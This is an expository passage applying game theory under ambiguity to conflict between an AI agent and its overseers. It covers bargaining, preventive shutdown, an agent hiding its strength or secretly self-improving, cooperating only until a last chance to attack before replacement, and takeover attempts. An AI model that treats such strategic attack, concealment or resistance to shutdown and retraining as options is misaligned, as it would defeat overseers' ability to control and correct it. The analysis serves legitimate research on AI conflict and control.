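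He finds two main reasons why rational leaders might still fight. They may have private information and a motive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. Goldstein, whose article appeared in *AI and Society* in 2025, argues that both problems would be unusually severe between AI and humanity. In his version of the model, war destroys a fraction d of the prize, so it is worth p(1 − d) to the agent. With even odds and a fifth of the prize destroyed, war is worth 0.4 to each side, and the agent's acceptable shares run from 0.4 to 0.6. (His paper gives the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), but this is what war is worth to the overseers, and the limit should be 1 minus that.)

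### The range of acceptable settlements

Under ambiguity, the chance of victory is no longer a single known probability. Suppose fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and both sides know only that the agent's chance of winning is between 0.3 and 0.7.

If both sides are ambiguity-neutral and use the midpoint, 0.5, each needs a share of at least 0.4. If both use maxmin, the agent assumes that its chance is 0.3 and accepts any share of at least 0.2. The overseers assume that the agent's chance is 0.7, so they also need only 0.2, and the agent's share can be as high as 0.8. If both sides judge by their best case, each assumes that its own chance is 0.7 and demands 0.6. These demands add up to 1.2, so no settlement satisfies both.

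Between these extremes, suppose both sides put weight α on the worst case and 1 − α on the best. Let the agent's chance of winning lie between L and H, let w = H − L, and let each side's cost be c. War is then worth

to the agent: αL + (1 − α)H − c

to the overseers: α(1 − H) + (1 − α)(1 − L) − c.

A settlement exists if these values add up to no more than 1. Their sum is 1 + (1 − 2α)w − 2c, so the condition is

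α ≥ 1/2 − c/w.

With c = 0.1 and w = 0.4, α must be at least 1/4.

| Weight on the worst case, α | Agent's shares acceptable to both |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| 1/2 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 1/4 | 0.5 only |
| 0 | none |

If α is at least one half, no amount of ambiguity can rule out a settlement. If α is lower, enough ambiguity can rule one out when the losses from fighting are small. With these numbers, even if the two sides have different attitudes to ambiguity, a settlement exists whenever their values of α add up to at least one half, so one maxmin side is enough. But the more cautious side gets worse terms; if the agent uses maxmin and the overseers judge by their best case, the agent's share can be no more than 0.4.

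Pessimism favours peace here because the settlement is certain and the outcome of war is ambiguous. Some evidence suggests that governments behave this way. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) describes a study in which states avoided starting wars when the possibility of other countries joining in made them unsure of winning. The article attributes this to ambiguity aversion, but a government that thought intervention likely would also hold back.

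### Disagreement about who would win

If each side in the 100-dollar example were certain of victory, each would demand 80 dollars and they would fight. Fearon argues that rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate, so any disagreement must come from private information. The sides could then avoid a war by sharing what they know, but they often have reasons not to. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate, because the Russians would not have believed a boast, and explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

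Some of Goldstein's reasons for expecting such failures are specific to AI. A war with AI might be fought mainly over information and control of the internet, and biological weapons might be useless against machines. AI systems may use surprising strategies in situations unlike those people tested them in. They may also make decisions in nanoseconds, and nobody knows how much that would help them. People who think AI systems will always be docile may put their own chance of victory at 100 percent and see no need to bargain. Bluffing could also work better than usual, because neither side would have a firm estimate to check the other's claims against.

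Ambiguity is a further cause of disagreement, and sharing information would not remove it. Two optimists could share everything they know, agree that the agent's chance of winning is between 0.3 and 0.7, and still each act as if their own chance were 70 percent. *Ambiguity causes conflict*, an online essay, describes something similar, though it uses "ambiguity" to mean unclear commitments. Before the First World War, Britain avoided saying whether it would fight for France. According to the essay, France and Germany each interpreted this silence in their own favour, with the French expecting British support and the Germans thinking British intervention unlikely.

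Pessimists, by contrast, can settle even when their estimates differ. Suppose the agent thinks its chance of winning is between 0.5 and 0.8, while the overseers think the agent's chance is between 0.2 and 0.5. If they use the midpoints, each demands 0.55 and they fight. If they use maxmin, each needs only 0.4 and they can settle. Billot, Chateauneuf and colleagues (1999) prove a general result of this kind in *Sharing Beliefs*. Risk-averse maxmin traders whose total wealth is certain have no reason to bet against each other if and only if at least one probability distribution belongs to all their sets. A war resembles a bet in which each side backs itself, and the cost of fighting is an extra reason to decline.

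Goldstein recommends better tests of AI capabilities, more research into how AI systems work, war games, and AI systems that analyse evidence as people do. These measures would help optimists, because pure optimists in the illustration could settle if the range of odds were no more than 0.2 wide. For maxmin sides the effect is mixed. The agent would accept a settlement that gave it 0.25 while its chance of victory could be as low as 0.3. If tests then showed that the odds were even, it would want at least 0.4.

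Work on ordinary uncertainty also suggests that more information can lead to war. Fey shows that, in a standard bargaining model, receiving several informative but imperfect signals can make war more likely than receiving none. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that as Britain became more certain about Hitler's aims, it concluded that it was unwilling to satisfy them and so decided to fight in 1939.

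Each side may also misjudge the other's attitude to ambiguity. Suppose ambiguity-neutral overseers make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. A maxmin agent would accept 0.2, while a neutral one would reject anything below 0.4. The overseers keep 0.6 for certain if they offer 0.4. If they offer 0.2, they keep 0.8 if the agent uses maxmin but otherwise get a war worth 0.4 to them. The lower offer is better if they think the agent is more likely than not to use maxmin, so they might knowingly accept a nearly 50% chance of war. An agent would therefore gain by seeming bold, whereas in the deterrence game it gained by seeming cautious.

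Tarar (2022), in *Risk preferences, uncertainty, and war*, reports a related result for sides that like risk. When each side knows what the other would accept, only a strong taste for risk causes war. But when the side making the offer is unsure whether the other will accept it, even a slightly stronger taste for risk makes war more likely.

### Power shifts

A settlement can also fail when the sides agree about the odds, if those odds are about to change. Suppose the prize is worth 1 in every period and each period counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The agent's chance of winning is 0.3 now but will be 0.7 from the next period on, and a war would reduce the overseers' payoff by 1.

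If the overseers fight now, their expected payoff is 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. If they wait, fighting will be worth only 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 to them, and the agent can then demand everything above that. Even if the agent demands nothing this period, waiting is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 to the overseers, so they fight.

Both sides would be better off if the agent took 0.35 in every period, because the overseers would get 6.5 in total and the agent 3.5, compared with at most 3 from a war. But the agent could not be trusted to keep to this once it could demand 0.8. In Fearon's general condition, where β is the discount factor and the agent's chance rises from p₁ to p₂, the overseers attack if

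βp₂ − p₁ > c_O(1 − β)².

The overseers strike preventively because they fear the peace they would eventually have to accept, even though they don't expect the agent to attack them later. The political scientist Levy distinguishes this preventive motive from preemption, in which a side does not want a war but feels it has no choice. He adds that even a limited shift in power can trigger a preventive strike.

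Goldstein expects power to shift towards AI for three reasons: capabilities have improved predictably as developers have used more data and computing power, some abilities have appeared suddenly in larger models, and AI systems that improve AI systems could make progress much faster. He considers sudden jumps the most dangerous, because rational sides may be able to adjust a bargain to a gradual change. This fits Powell's finding that large, rapid shifts in power are the common mechanism behind several seemingly different kinds of war.

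Some bargains would themselves shift power. If an agent with an even chance of winning accepted an off-switch, its chance might fall to 0.1. If fighting also caused it losses worth 0.1, war would then be worth nothing to it, and the overseers could take away whatever they had promised in return. Goldstein sees the same difficulty in a right to self-improvement, where any compromise gives the agent some additional power. Fearon notes, however, that such disputes lead to war only if even the smallest possible concession changes the odds a great deal. An off-switch is close to all-or-nothing, but the sides could exchange access to computing power in small steps.

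Goldstein's proposed remedy is to limit how fast capabilities grow and to rule out recursive self-improvement. Overseers are better placed to do this than most declining powers, because their own decisions largely determine how fast their rival grows. They would still need to see what the agent was doing.

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) studies states that invest in military power. If rivals can observe the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace survives. If the investment can go undetected, a state may be tempted to make it, and its rival may attack without conclusive evidence. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* gives the example of Iran, which says its nuclear programme is peaceful but would say the same if it were not. An AI agent's assurance that it was not secretly improving itself would be weak evidence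 for the same reason.

### When waiting is ambiguous

Even if overseers are unsure whether power will shift, their doubt may be enough to make them act. Suppose they can secure a payoff of 0.6 now by shutting the agent down. If they wait, they expect with probability 0.7 that the agent will remain manageable and useful, which is worth 0.9 to them. Otherwise its power grows until they can keep only 0.2. Without ambiguity, waiting is worth

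0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69,

so they wait. With a pessimism weight γ of 0.2 and no optimism, it is worth

0.8 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.592,

so they act. The threshold is a γ of about 18 percent. A little optimism can reverse the decision, since adding an optimism weight of 0.1 raises the value of waiting to 0.613.

Pessimism leads to a strike here because the outcome of peace, unlike that of the settlements above, is ambiguous. Power shifts make a strike more likely because they leave the overseers fairly sure of what they can achieve today but unsure of what they can achieve later. Unpredictable jumps in capability add to that doubt even if the average rate of progress stays the same.

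The conclusion depends on how certain the overseers are that a shutdown would work. If a shutdown worked two times in three, and was worth 0.9 when it worked and 0 when it failed, its expected value would still be 0.6. But with a γ of 0.2, it would be worth only 0.48, and the overseers would wait. A reliable shutdown mechanism can therefore make ambiguity-averse overseers quicker to use it. Overseers who also had a reliable way to limit the agent later would have less reason to shut it down early. If that limit raised the worst payoff of waiting from 0.2 to 0.5, waiting would be worth at least 0.724 with a γ of 0.2.

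Powell describes another reason to act early. A state may fight because the cost of deterring its rival year after year is greater than the expected cost of removing the threat. Permanent close monitoring of a compliant agent could be expensive in the same way.

### Missing focal points

Goldstein's third cause of war concerns how far a conflict escalates. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit their attacks and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one side escalates, it gets 0.3 and the other gets 0. A side that expects the other to limit its attacks will do the same as long as its γ is at most one half, because 0.4(1 − γ) is then at least 0.3(1 − γ) + 0.1γ. This threshold allows for much more fear than the one in the mutual-fear game, which is 10 percent.

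Forming the expectation is harder, since each side has to know which limits the other will respect. Schelling argued that people rely on focal points, solutions that stand out to everyone without discussion. Armies have stopped at coastlines and refrained from using gas or nuclear weapons because each side expected the other to do the same. Such limits usually need some symmetry, as when a country spares its enemy's cities partly to protect its own.

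An AI system might have no cities, civilians or territory. Its data centres might be inside human cities, so people could not attack them without killing other people. Tit for tat, in which each side responds in kind, also fails if no comparable response is available. Goldstein suggests creating symmetries. People could design AIs with bodies, separate civilian systems from military ones, or publish a list matching each human city with a computing cluster of similar value. They could also give AIs a territory, such as Antarctica.

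Several of these remedies conflict with others. Territory would give AIs a clear border to defend, but they could also use it to grow stronger, which would bring back the problem of power shifts. Goldstein also proposes building AIs with varied designs so that they struggle to act together, but a divided group of AIs might be unable to make or keep a settlement. His other proposals include trade, which contract rights would support, and democratic institutions, either in a separate AI state or through citizenship in existing states. He bases the proposal for democratic institutions on the finding that democracies almost never fight each other, but those democracies were all run by people, so the finding may not apply to AIs.

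Focal points also matter for reaching a settlement. In the illustration, maxmin sides could agree on any share from 0.2 to 0.8, which leaves them much to argue about. An equal split stands out only if both sides can say what they are dividing and value it similarly.

### Settlements that nobody can enforce

No court could enforce a promise not to attack, but in the simplest model, agreements in these ranges hold without enforcement. If the agent's share is 0.5 and war is worth less than 0.5 to each side, neither gains by attacking.

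That answer fails if attacking first improves the odds. Suppose the agent would win with probability 0.7 if it attacked first and 0.3 if the overseers did. The agent would then refrain from attacking only if its share were at least 0.6, and the overseers would refrain only if the agent's share were at most 0.4. Fearon compares such sides to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but cannot trust each other not to shoot first. As Powell stresses, a bargain that both prefer to war still exists in such cases, but the sides can't commit themselves to it.

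The answer also fails if the ambiguity disappears after the sides have settled. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (Taylor, 2024) models a government that offers rebels a share of a country's resources before either side knows how strong the rebels will be. Once both find out, either can reject the split and fight. If war leaves at least half the resources intact, no split guarantees peace when uncertainty exceeds a certain level.

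In the 0.3 to 0.7 example, if the agent's chance of winning turns out to be 0.7, it will fight rather than accept a share below 0.6. If the chance turns out to be 0.3, the overseers will fight rather than give it more than 0.4. No share prevents a fight in both cases. Two optimists would set the same limits. Maxmin sides may therefore sign a settlement only because they don't know the odds, and break it when they learn them. A settlement can be safe whatever they learn only if the range of odds is no wider than their combined costs of fighting, which are 0.2 in this case.

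The parties may also have opposite interests in resolving the uncertainty. Taylor finds that as long as the government prefers to guarantee peace, greater uncertainty forces it to offer the rebels more. If uncertainty grows further, the government stops guaranteeing peace, offers them less and accepts some risk of war. An agent might likewise conceal its strength to get a better offer, but conceal so much that the overseers stop trying to satisfy it.

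One reply to the objection is that AI systems may be better than people at making binding promises. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, considers agents that could commit themselves to a bargaining procedure and let others verify the commitment. An agent could commit, for example, to accept an even split only from an opponent bound by a similar rule. Binding commitments would also help with power shifts, because an agent could promise not to exploit its later strength.

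But commitment can also cause conflict, since two agents might lock themselves into incompatible demands. DiGiovanni's model also concerns bargaining between AIs, and assumes that their commitments are fully credible and that they have no private information. Human overseers, such as a company or government, cannot show an agent a program that determines what they will do. Even if the agent could prove that it would keep a settlement, it would have to take the overseers' word that they would not shut it down.

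## Repeated and sequential play

An agent and its overseers would probably deal with each other many times, and each could see the other's past actions before choosing again. A side that attacked or broke a promise would risk retaliation in later rounds. But if both sides know which round is the last, this deterrent disappears completely, by the standard backward induction argument.

### Backward induction

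Backward induction solves a game by starting from the last move and working back to the first. In the prisoner's dilemma with Salib and Goldstein's payoffs, each side gets 3000 if neither attacks and 1000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5000 and the other gets 0. Suppose the two sides play this game twice and add up their payoffs. Both must survive an attack in the first round to play the second, so an attack here has to be something like sabotage by the agent or a temporary cut in the agent's computing power by its overseers.

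In the second of two rounds, attacking is better whatever happened before, because no round follows. Both sides know this in the first round, so they attack then too, since restraint would earn no reward later. The same reasoning works for any known number of rounds. Over a hundred rounds, each side gets 100,000, when mutual restraint would have given it 300,000.

The weak point of the backward induction argument is that it doesn't settle what a player should conclude from a move it rules out. If rational players always attack, a side that sees restraint has met an opponent who is irrational or reasons differently, so it is unclear why that side should predict the remaining rounds as if the opponent were rational. *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* reports that researchers have reached apparently contradictory conclusions on this. Some derive backward induction from common knowledge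 of rationality, while others find such common knowledge problematic or inconsistent in games with several moves.

### Two rounds under ambiguity

Dow and Werlang showed that backward induction can break down under ambiguity even in a game played only twice. This example applies their definition of equilibrium to the payoffs above. Each side expects the other to show restraint in the first round and attack in the second, whatever happens in the first. But neither side can rule out that the other will attack in the first round and then, in the second, copy its opponent's first-round move.

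Suppose each side has a belief of 0.4 in "restrain, then attack" and 0 in "attack, then copy", but is sure that the opponent will follow one of the two. The remaining 0.6 represents doubt about which one the opponent will follow.

| Own plan | Opponent restrains, then attacks | Opponent attacks, then copies | Choquet value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain, then attack | 4000 | 5000 | 4000 |
| Attack twice | 6000 | 2000 | 3600 |

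"Restrain, then attack" has the highest value of any plan. It is also the only plan in the support, because the set of all other plans has a capacity of 0. Both sides can therefore hold this belief in equilibrium, and they show restraint in the first round. With these payoffs, this equilibrium requires the doubt to exceed one half.

Backward induction fails because it treats the opponent's last move as fixed. Each side correctly expects an attack in the last round, but it also gives weight to an opponent whose last move depends on the side's own first move, and against that opponent a first-round attack would leave that side worse off. With ordinary probabilities, restraint would require at least a 40 percent chance of "attack, then copy". This would put that plan in the support, where it does not belong because copying restraint in the last round is never a best reply. Lo's definition, which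 uses the union of the supports, rules out the equilibrium for the same reason. The choice of definition already mattered in the 1992 version of Dow and Werlang's paper, which offered two definitions of equilibrium and used one of them to show the breakdown of backward induction.

The doubt also has to exclude an opponent who attacks in both rounds regardless, because the worst case would then be 1000 from restraint and 2000 from attacking. Neo-additive beliefs include that possibility, since they cover every plan the opponent could follow. Optimism also makes attacking more attractive, because the best possible payoff is 10,000 for a side that attacks in the first round and 8000 for one that opens with restraint. Sides with neo-additive beliefs therefore attack in both rounds, whatever their γ and λ. These results do not depend on how the sides revise their beliefs after the first round,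 because attacking is the best last move whatever they have learned.

### A small chance of an unusual opponent

A player with ordinary probabilities may also show restraint if the opponent might play tit for tat. Suppose the opponent does so with probability p, opening with restraint and then copying the player's first move, and otherwise always attacks. Opening with restraint and attacking in the last round is worth 1000 + 7000p, and attacking twice is worth 2000 + 4000p, so opening with restraint is better when p is above 1/3. If p is ambiguous, a maxmin player evaluates both plans at the lowest possible p, so ambiguity aversion makes restraint less likely here.

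In a long game, a much smaller chance is enough. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, suppose that one player assigns a small probability ε to the other being committed to tit for tat. The argument runs as follows:

1. If an uncommitted player ever departs from tit for tat, it reveals that it is uncommitted. Backward induction then applies, and both sides attack in every remaining round.
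2. Such a player can gain only a limited amount from a surprise attack, but it gives up the benefits of cooperation in all later rounds. While enough rounds remain, it does better to imitate tit for tat.
3. The other player would lose by provoking an opponent that behaves in this way, so it mostly cooperates as well.

With the payoffs used here, the formula from Kreps and colleagues implies that an uncommitted player certainly imitates tit for tat when more than 6/ε + 2 rounds remain. If ε is 1 percent, that is 602 rounds. The number of rounds in which anyone attacks is bounded however long the game is, so a long enough game is mostly peaceful. Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are loose and that attacks may be much rarer.

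During this kind of peace, committed and uncommitted players behave identically until the end approaches, so the other player has no reason to revise the estimate of ε before then. Likewise, if an agent had a strategic reason to build a long record of cooperation, its overseers could learn little from that record about what it would do at its last opportunity. This weakens Mossakowski and Grass's hope that earlier dealings could establish trust.

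Cooperation can survive even when both players know that neither is committed to tit for tat, as long as one is unsure whether the other knows this, or whether the other knows that the first knows it. Doubt about a player's preferences sustains cooperation less reliably. When each side thinks the other might prefer mutual restraint to attacking alone, Kreps and colleagues find an equilibrium in which both cooperate until the last few rounds, but also others without lasting cooperation. If only one side's preferences are in doubt, both attack throughout. Overseers' uncertainty about an agent's goals would therefore not sustain cooperation if everyone knew that the overseers would gain from attacking alone.

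### An agent's last opportunity

An agent's last round might be the day before its scheduled replacement, or its last task with access to a sensitive system. An agent that intended to attack in that round would have reason to cooperate until then. Overseers who understood this would restrict it a little earlier, so the agent would want to act before they did. Applying the same reasoning to each earlier round, by backward induction, would rule out cooperation even in the first.

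The chain of backward reasoning requires a known last round. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible. In a simpler model, each round is followed by another with probability c, and each side responds to any attack by attacking in every later round. Restraint is worth 3000/(1 − c) and an attack is worth 5000 + 1000c/(1 − c), so restraint is better when c is above one half.

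But an agent that doesn't know when the interaction will end may still attack. Suppose c could be anything from 0.3 to 0.9. An ambiguity-neutral agent that uses the midpoint, 0.6, values restraint at 7500 and an attack at 6500, so it holds back. A maxmin agent uses 0.3, which gives about 4290 for restraint and 5430 for an attack, so it attacks. It treats every opportunity as probably the last. The overseers should therefore avoid fixing a final date and give the agent good reason to expect further dealings.

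### Beliefs after a surprise

When play has several stages, each player must revise its beliefs as it observes events. Bayes' rule, the standard method, divides by the probability of the observed event, so it is undefined after an event with probability zero. Many equilibria then become possible, depending on what the analyst assumes players would believe after an unexpected move.

Eichberger and Kelsey (2004), in *Sequential Two-Player Games with Ambiguity*, study games in which one player responds after seeing the other's move. The response must be a best reply to the second player's revised beliefs after every possible first move. The player revises these beliefs with the Dempster-Shafer rule, which is pessimistic and can be applied even after a move with a capacity of 0, provided the player had not fully ruled the move out. As the ambiguity shrinks, the equilibria approach those of the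 standard theory, and assumptions about the ambiguity can help to choose between them.

Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2017), in *Ambiguity and the Centipede Game*, extend the analysis to games with many stages and use a different method, generalised Bayesian updating. Let δ be a player's total doubt, γ + λ, and let π(E) be the probability with which it expected the event E that it then observed. Its new total doubt is

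δ′ = δ / (δ + (1 − δ) · π(E)),

and the share of pessimism in that doubt stays the same. The less the player expected the event, the more its doubt grows. After a complete surprise δ′ is 1, so the player considers only the worst and best cases.

The table compares three rules for a player that starts with γ = 0.04 and λ = 0.01. The third is an optimistic counterpart of the Dempster-Shafer rule.

| Rule | After an event expected with probability 10% | After a complete surprise |
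|---|---|---|
| Generalised Bayesian | γ = 0.28, λ = 0.07 | γ = 0.8, λ = 0.2 |
| Dempster-Shafer | γ = 0.30, λ = 0 | γ = 1, λ = 0 |
| Optimistic | γ = 0, λ = 0.10 | γ = 0, λ = 1 |

Eichberger and colleagues prefer the generalised rule because it treats a person's attitude to ambiguity as a stable trait. Under the other two rules, everyone becomes a pure pessimist or a pure optimist after any new information.

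The generalised rule can still produce strange results. Suppose overseers with a γ of 0.05 and no optimism are about to play the mutual-fear game, and the agent finishes a routine task early, which is no evidence about its intentions. If they had thought an early finish less than 47 percent likely, their γ would still rise above 0.1 and they would strike. The Dempster-Shafer rule gives the same result, because the two rules agree for pure pessimists. Under the optimistic rule, the overseers' doubt would vanish and they would hold back. Greater doubt seems reasonable after a move that undermines the overseers' whole understanding of the agent, but not after every minor surprise.

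### The centipede game

The centipede game, which Rosenthal (1981) introduced in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, shows how much such rules can matter. In the version that Eichberger and colleagues use, a two-pound coin and many one-pound coins lie on a table, and two players take turns. On each turn, a player either takes the two-pound coin, which ends the game, or picks up two one-pound coins, keeps one and gives the other to the opponent, and the game continues. If the player with the last turn also shares, the opponent gets the two-pound coin.

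The last player does better by taking the two-pound coin, so the player before should take it first, and so on back to the start. Backward induction predicts that the first player takes two pounds immediately and the other gets nothing, however many coins are on the table.

Compared with stopping now, continuing leaves a player one pound worse off if the opponent stops next and at least two pounds better off if the opponent continues. Rosenthal thought players should assign a probability to each later move, as someone making a decision alone would. On that view, continuing has the higher expected payoff when the player thinks the opponent is more than 1/3 likely to continue.

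Eichberger and colleagues find three outcomes when both players have the same neo-additive attitudes and at least some doubt:

| Attitudes | Outcome |
|---|---|
| λ is above 1/3 | Both continue until the last move, when the second player stops |
| More than 2/3 of the doubt is pessimistic | The first player stops at once |
| Neither | The game ends at one of the last three moves |

The first result holds because a player who continues loses one pound if the opponent stops and gains two pounds if the opponent continues. A player who expects the opponent to stop still gives weight λ to the opponent continuing, so continuing is worthwhile when λ exceeds 1/3.

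The third result depends on surprise. Suppose γ and λ are both 0.25, and everyone expects the first player to stop at once. If that player continues instead, the second player is completely surprised and gives equal weight to the best and worst cases. The weight on the best case, 1/2, is more than 1/3, so the second player continues too. The first player would therefore do better by continuing, which contradicts the expectation of an immediate stop. Players in this case cannot share an expectation of one definite stopping point, but the game still lasts almost to the end.

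Even a tiny amount of doubt has this effect if more than a third of it is optimistic, although the game ends at once if there is no doubt. Eichberger and colleagues warn against using the limit as doubt approaches zero to select among standard equilibria.

The prediction fails if players update by the Dempster-Shafer rule instead, because a player who has seen even one move then has no optimism left. If the players start with some pessimism, the second player always stops at the first opportunity, so the game ends by the second move.

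In a standoff, the overseers might gradually give an agent more access in exchange for more valuable work. The stakes would be higher than in the centipede game, where a disappointed player loses only a pound. If continuing risked a loss of 9 for a gain of 1, the optimism λ needed to continue would be 90 percent. Moderate optimism could sustain small steps at the start of the exchange but not large ones later.

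Optimism can also delay a settlement. When players take turns proposing how to divide a prize that shrinks with each round of delay, standard theory predicts immediate agreement. Eichberger and colleagues give conditions under which an optimist first demands everything, is refused, and accepts the other side's offer in the next round.

### Treating a surprise as a sign of irrationality

Rothe (2011), in *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in extensive games*, explains unexpected moves differently. If a theory identifies the rational moves, a player who makes any other move has shown itself to be irrational, and the theory doesn't predict what it will do next, so the opponent should prepare for the worst. Rothe objects that Kreps and colleagues have to specify how an unusual player behaves before seeing any evidence, and that their unusual players are rational ones with different preferences.

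Rothe adds a first move to the earlier example of a choice between a certain 0 and a risky 1 or −99. Ann can stop and get 4, or continue. If she continues, Bob must choose between caution and trust without seeing whether her action is harmless or harmful. The harmless action is always better for her but gives her at most 3. Under standard theory, Bob should trust her if she continues. Rothe says he should be cautious, because she has given up 4 for at most 3.

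The conclusion is less clear when continuing could be rational. Suppose stopping gives Ann only 2, while continuing and choosing the harmless action gives her 3 if Bob is cautious and 1 if he trusts her. If the chance that she is irrational is 0.1 percent, a rational Ann continues about 10 percent of the time and Bob trusts her half the time. Once that chance reaches 1 percent, Bob is always cautious and a rational Ann always continues.

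By this reasoning, an agent that gave something up as a gesture of goodwill could alarm its overseers, who might take the gesture as evidence of a malfunction if they could not see what the agent gained. Rothe uses the Dempster-Shafer rule but says that its details do not matter as long as it allows that an irrational player might do anything.

*Uncertainty Aversion and Backward Induction* (Rothe, 2000) applies a milder version to the centipede game. If the players' aversion to uncertainty is limited and the game is long enough, they continue early in the game and stop late. Cooperation in this model does not require optimism, as it does in Eichberger and colleagues' model, so the two theories differ on whether making people or agents more pessimistic would always end cooperation.

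### Promises that the overseers might break

Suppose overseers promise not to retrain an agent if it reveals that its goals differ from the ones they intended. As in the earlier disclosure example, the agent gets 6 if it discloses and they leave it alone, 0 if it discloses and they retrain it, and 2 if it takes a safer course.

In Eichberger and colleagues' equilibrium, players expect others to carry out a threat or promise only if doing so will be a best reply when the time comes. If the overseers would rather keep their promise, the agent values disclosure at 6(1 − γ) and discloses when γ is below 2/3. If they would rather break it, the agent values disclosure at 6λ and discloses only when λ is above 1/3. So a promise the overseers would rather break can still persuade an optimistic agent, and a threat they would rather not carry out can still deter a pessimistic one.

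Overseers may also make the promise sincerely and later want to break it. Suppose they have a γ of 0.1 and no optimism. They think there is a 20 percent chance that the agent will reveal unintended goals, and they expect it to behave well either way. If it reveals no such goals, they get 2 when it behaves well and −6 when it turns on them. If it does reveal them, retraining it gives the overseers 1, while leaving it alone gives them 4 when it behaves well and −6 when it turns on them.

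| Overseers' valuation | Keep the promise | Retrain |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent decides | 1.56 | 1.02 |
| After it reveals its goals | 0.43 | 1 |

Before disclosure, pessimism does not affect the overseers' choice, because a hidden enemy is the worst case under either plan. Disclosure rules out a hidden enemy but raises the overseers' γ to 36 percent. Retraining would prevent the worst case that remains, so they break their promise. If they had considered disclosure more than 26 percent likely, γ would have risen less and they would have kept the promise. Preparing overseers for bad news could therefore make their promises more reliable. They would also keep the promise under the optimistic updating rule, because their doubt would disappear.

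Lo (1995), in *Extensive Form Games with Uncertainty Averse Players*, explains that such reversals do not affect a player who maximises ordinary expected utility. A plan that is best at the start remains best as long as events do not contradict the player's beliefs. None of the usual updating rules guarantees this for a maxmin player, although a particular plan may still remain best. Lo therefore requires a plan to be best at every point the player thinks the game might reach, which excludes the overseers' original plan. He assumes a version of the Dempster-Shafer rule, but only one of his propositions depends on it.

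Eichberger and colleagues also require each action to be best even at points that nobody expects to reach. Their players plan consistently, meaning they foresee their own changes of mind and choose only plans they will carry out. Overseers who planned this way would not make the promise in good faith. Hanany and colleagues instead use an updating rule that keeps players to their original plans. The drawback, as Eichberger and colleagues point out, is that options no longer available can still affect a decision. The overseers would leave the agent alone partly because of what it might have done if it had stayed silent.

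A player could also give up the later choice. Eichberger and colleagues mention handing the plan to a referee or signing an enforceable contract, and argue that a model should include such arrangements explicitly. In this example, before the agent disclosed anything, the overseers would have to give control of retraining to someone who could not change the terms in response to what it revealed.

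## What experiments show about people and AI systems

In the mutual-fear game, peace requires each side's pessimism weight γ to be at most 10 percent. Experiments with people give some idea of whether their weights are higher than that. Studies of AI systems are newer, and most of them measure something other than ambiguity aversion.

### Games that people played once

In 2001 Goeree and Holt published experiments on games that each had two or more versions with different payoffs. People played much as Nash equilibrium predicts in one version but not in another. Eichberger and Kelsey (2008), in *Are the Treasures of Game Theory Ambiguous?*, argue that equilibrium under ambiguity explains most of the results in the five games that people played only once. They took γ and λ from Kilka and Weber's experiment on financial choices instead of fitting them to these results. Kilka and Weber's estimates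 imply a γ between 0.16 and 0.37 and a λ between 0.16 and 0.38, and both average 0.26.

One of the five games closely resembles the mutual-fear game. Two players each choose an effort from 110 to 170, and each gets the lower of the two efforts minus c times their own effort. Any matching pair of efforts is a Nash equilibrium, whether c is 0.1 or 0.9. When c was 0.1, 60 percent of people chose an effort in the highest of six bands. When c was 0.9, only 15 percent did, and half chose one in the lowest band.

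When c is 0.9, a player who adds a unit of effort gains 0.1 if the other player matches it and loses 0.9 otherwise. A player with a γ above 0.1 therefore wants to choose less effort than any level the two might agree on. The threshold is the same for restraint in the mutual-fear game, where the ratio of gain to loss is also 1 to 9. All of Kilka and Weber's values for γ are above 0.1.

In another game, one player could take 30 for certain or choose among three actions that might pay up to 50 but might also lose 100 or more. The certain option is not part of any Nash equilibrium, yet 68 percent chose it, as a player with a γ above about 0.1 would. Loss aversion, a special dislike of losing money, seems not to be the main reason, because 64 percent still chose the certain option when 300 was added to every payoff so that nobody could lose. When one of the risky actions could pay 400, 84 percent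 chose that action, which fits any γ below 0.57.

The third example needs optimism. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Column player chooses left | Column player chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Row player chooses top | 320, 40 | 40, 80 |
| Row player chooses bottom | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

In the Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses top half the time, whatever the size of their prize in the first cell, because these odds make the column player indifferent between left and right. When the prize was 80, 48 percent of row players chose top. When it was 320, 96 percent did, although 84 percent of column players chose right. Suppose a row player expects right but gives weight λ (optimism) to the best payoff and γ (pessimism) to the worst. Top is then worth 40 + 280λ and bottom 80 − 40γ, so top is better when 7λ + γ is above 1. With both weights at their average value of 0.26, the sum is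 2.08. Without optimism, it cannot exceed 1, so the player would never prefer top.

The deterrence game has the same structure as the game in Goeree and Holt's experiment, where people responded strongly to their own prize. It would therefore be unwise to rely on the Nash prediction that an AI is no more likely to attempt a takeover when it has more to gain from one.

Eichberger and Kelsey's theory fits less well in the traveller's dilemma, where two people each claim between 180 and 300 cents. Both get the lower claim, and whoever claimed more pays a penalty to the other. Nash equilibrium predicts claims of 180 for any penalty above 1 cent. With a penalty of 180, nearly 80 percent of people claimed 185 or less, but with a penalty of 5, nearly 80 percent claimed 295 or more. The theory predicts the first result. For the second, it predicts a mixture of 299 and some claim between 268 and 291,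 which accounts for only part of what people did. The fifth game has several equilibria with or without ambiguity, so the theory makes no definite prediction.

### Mistakes and limited reasoning

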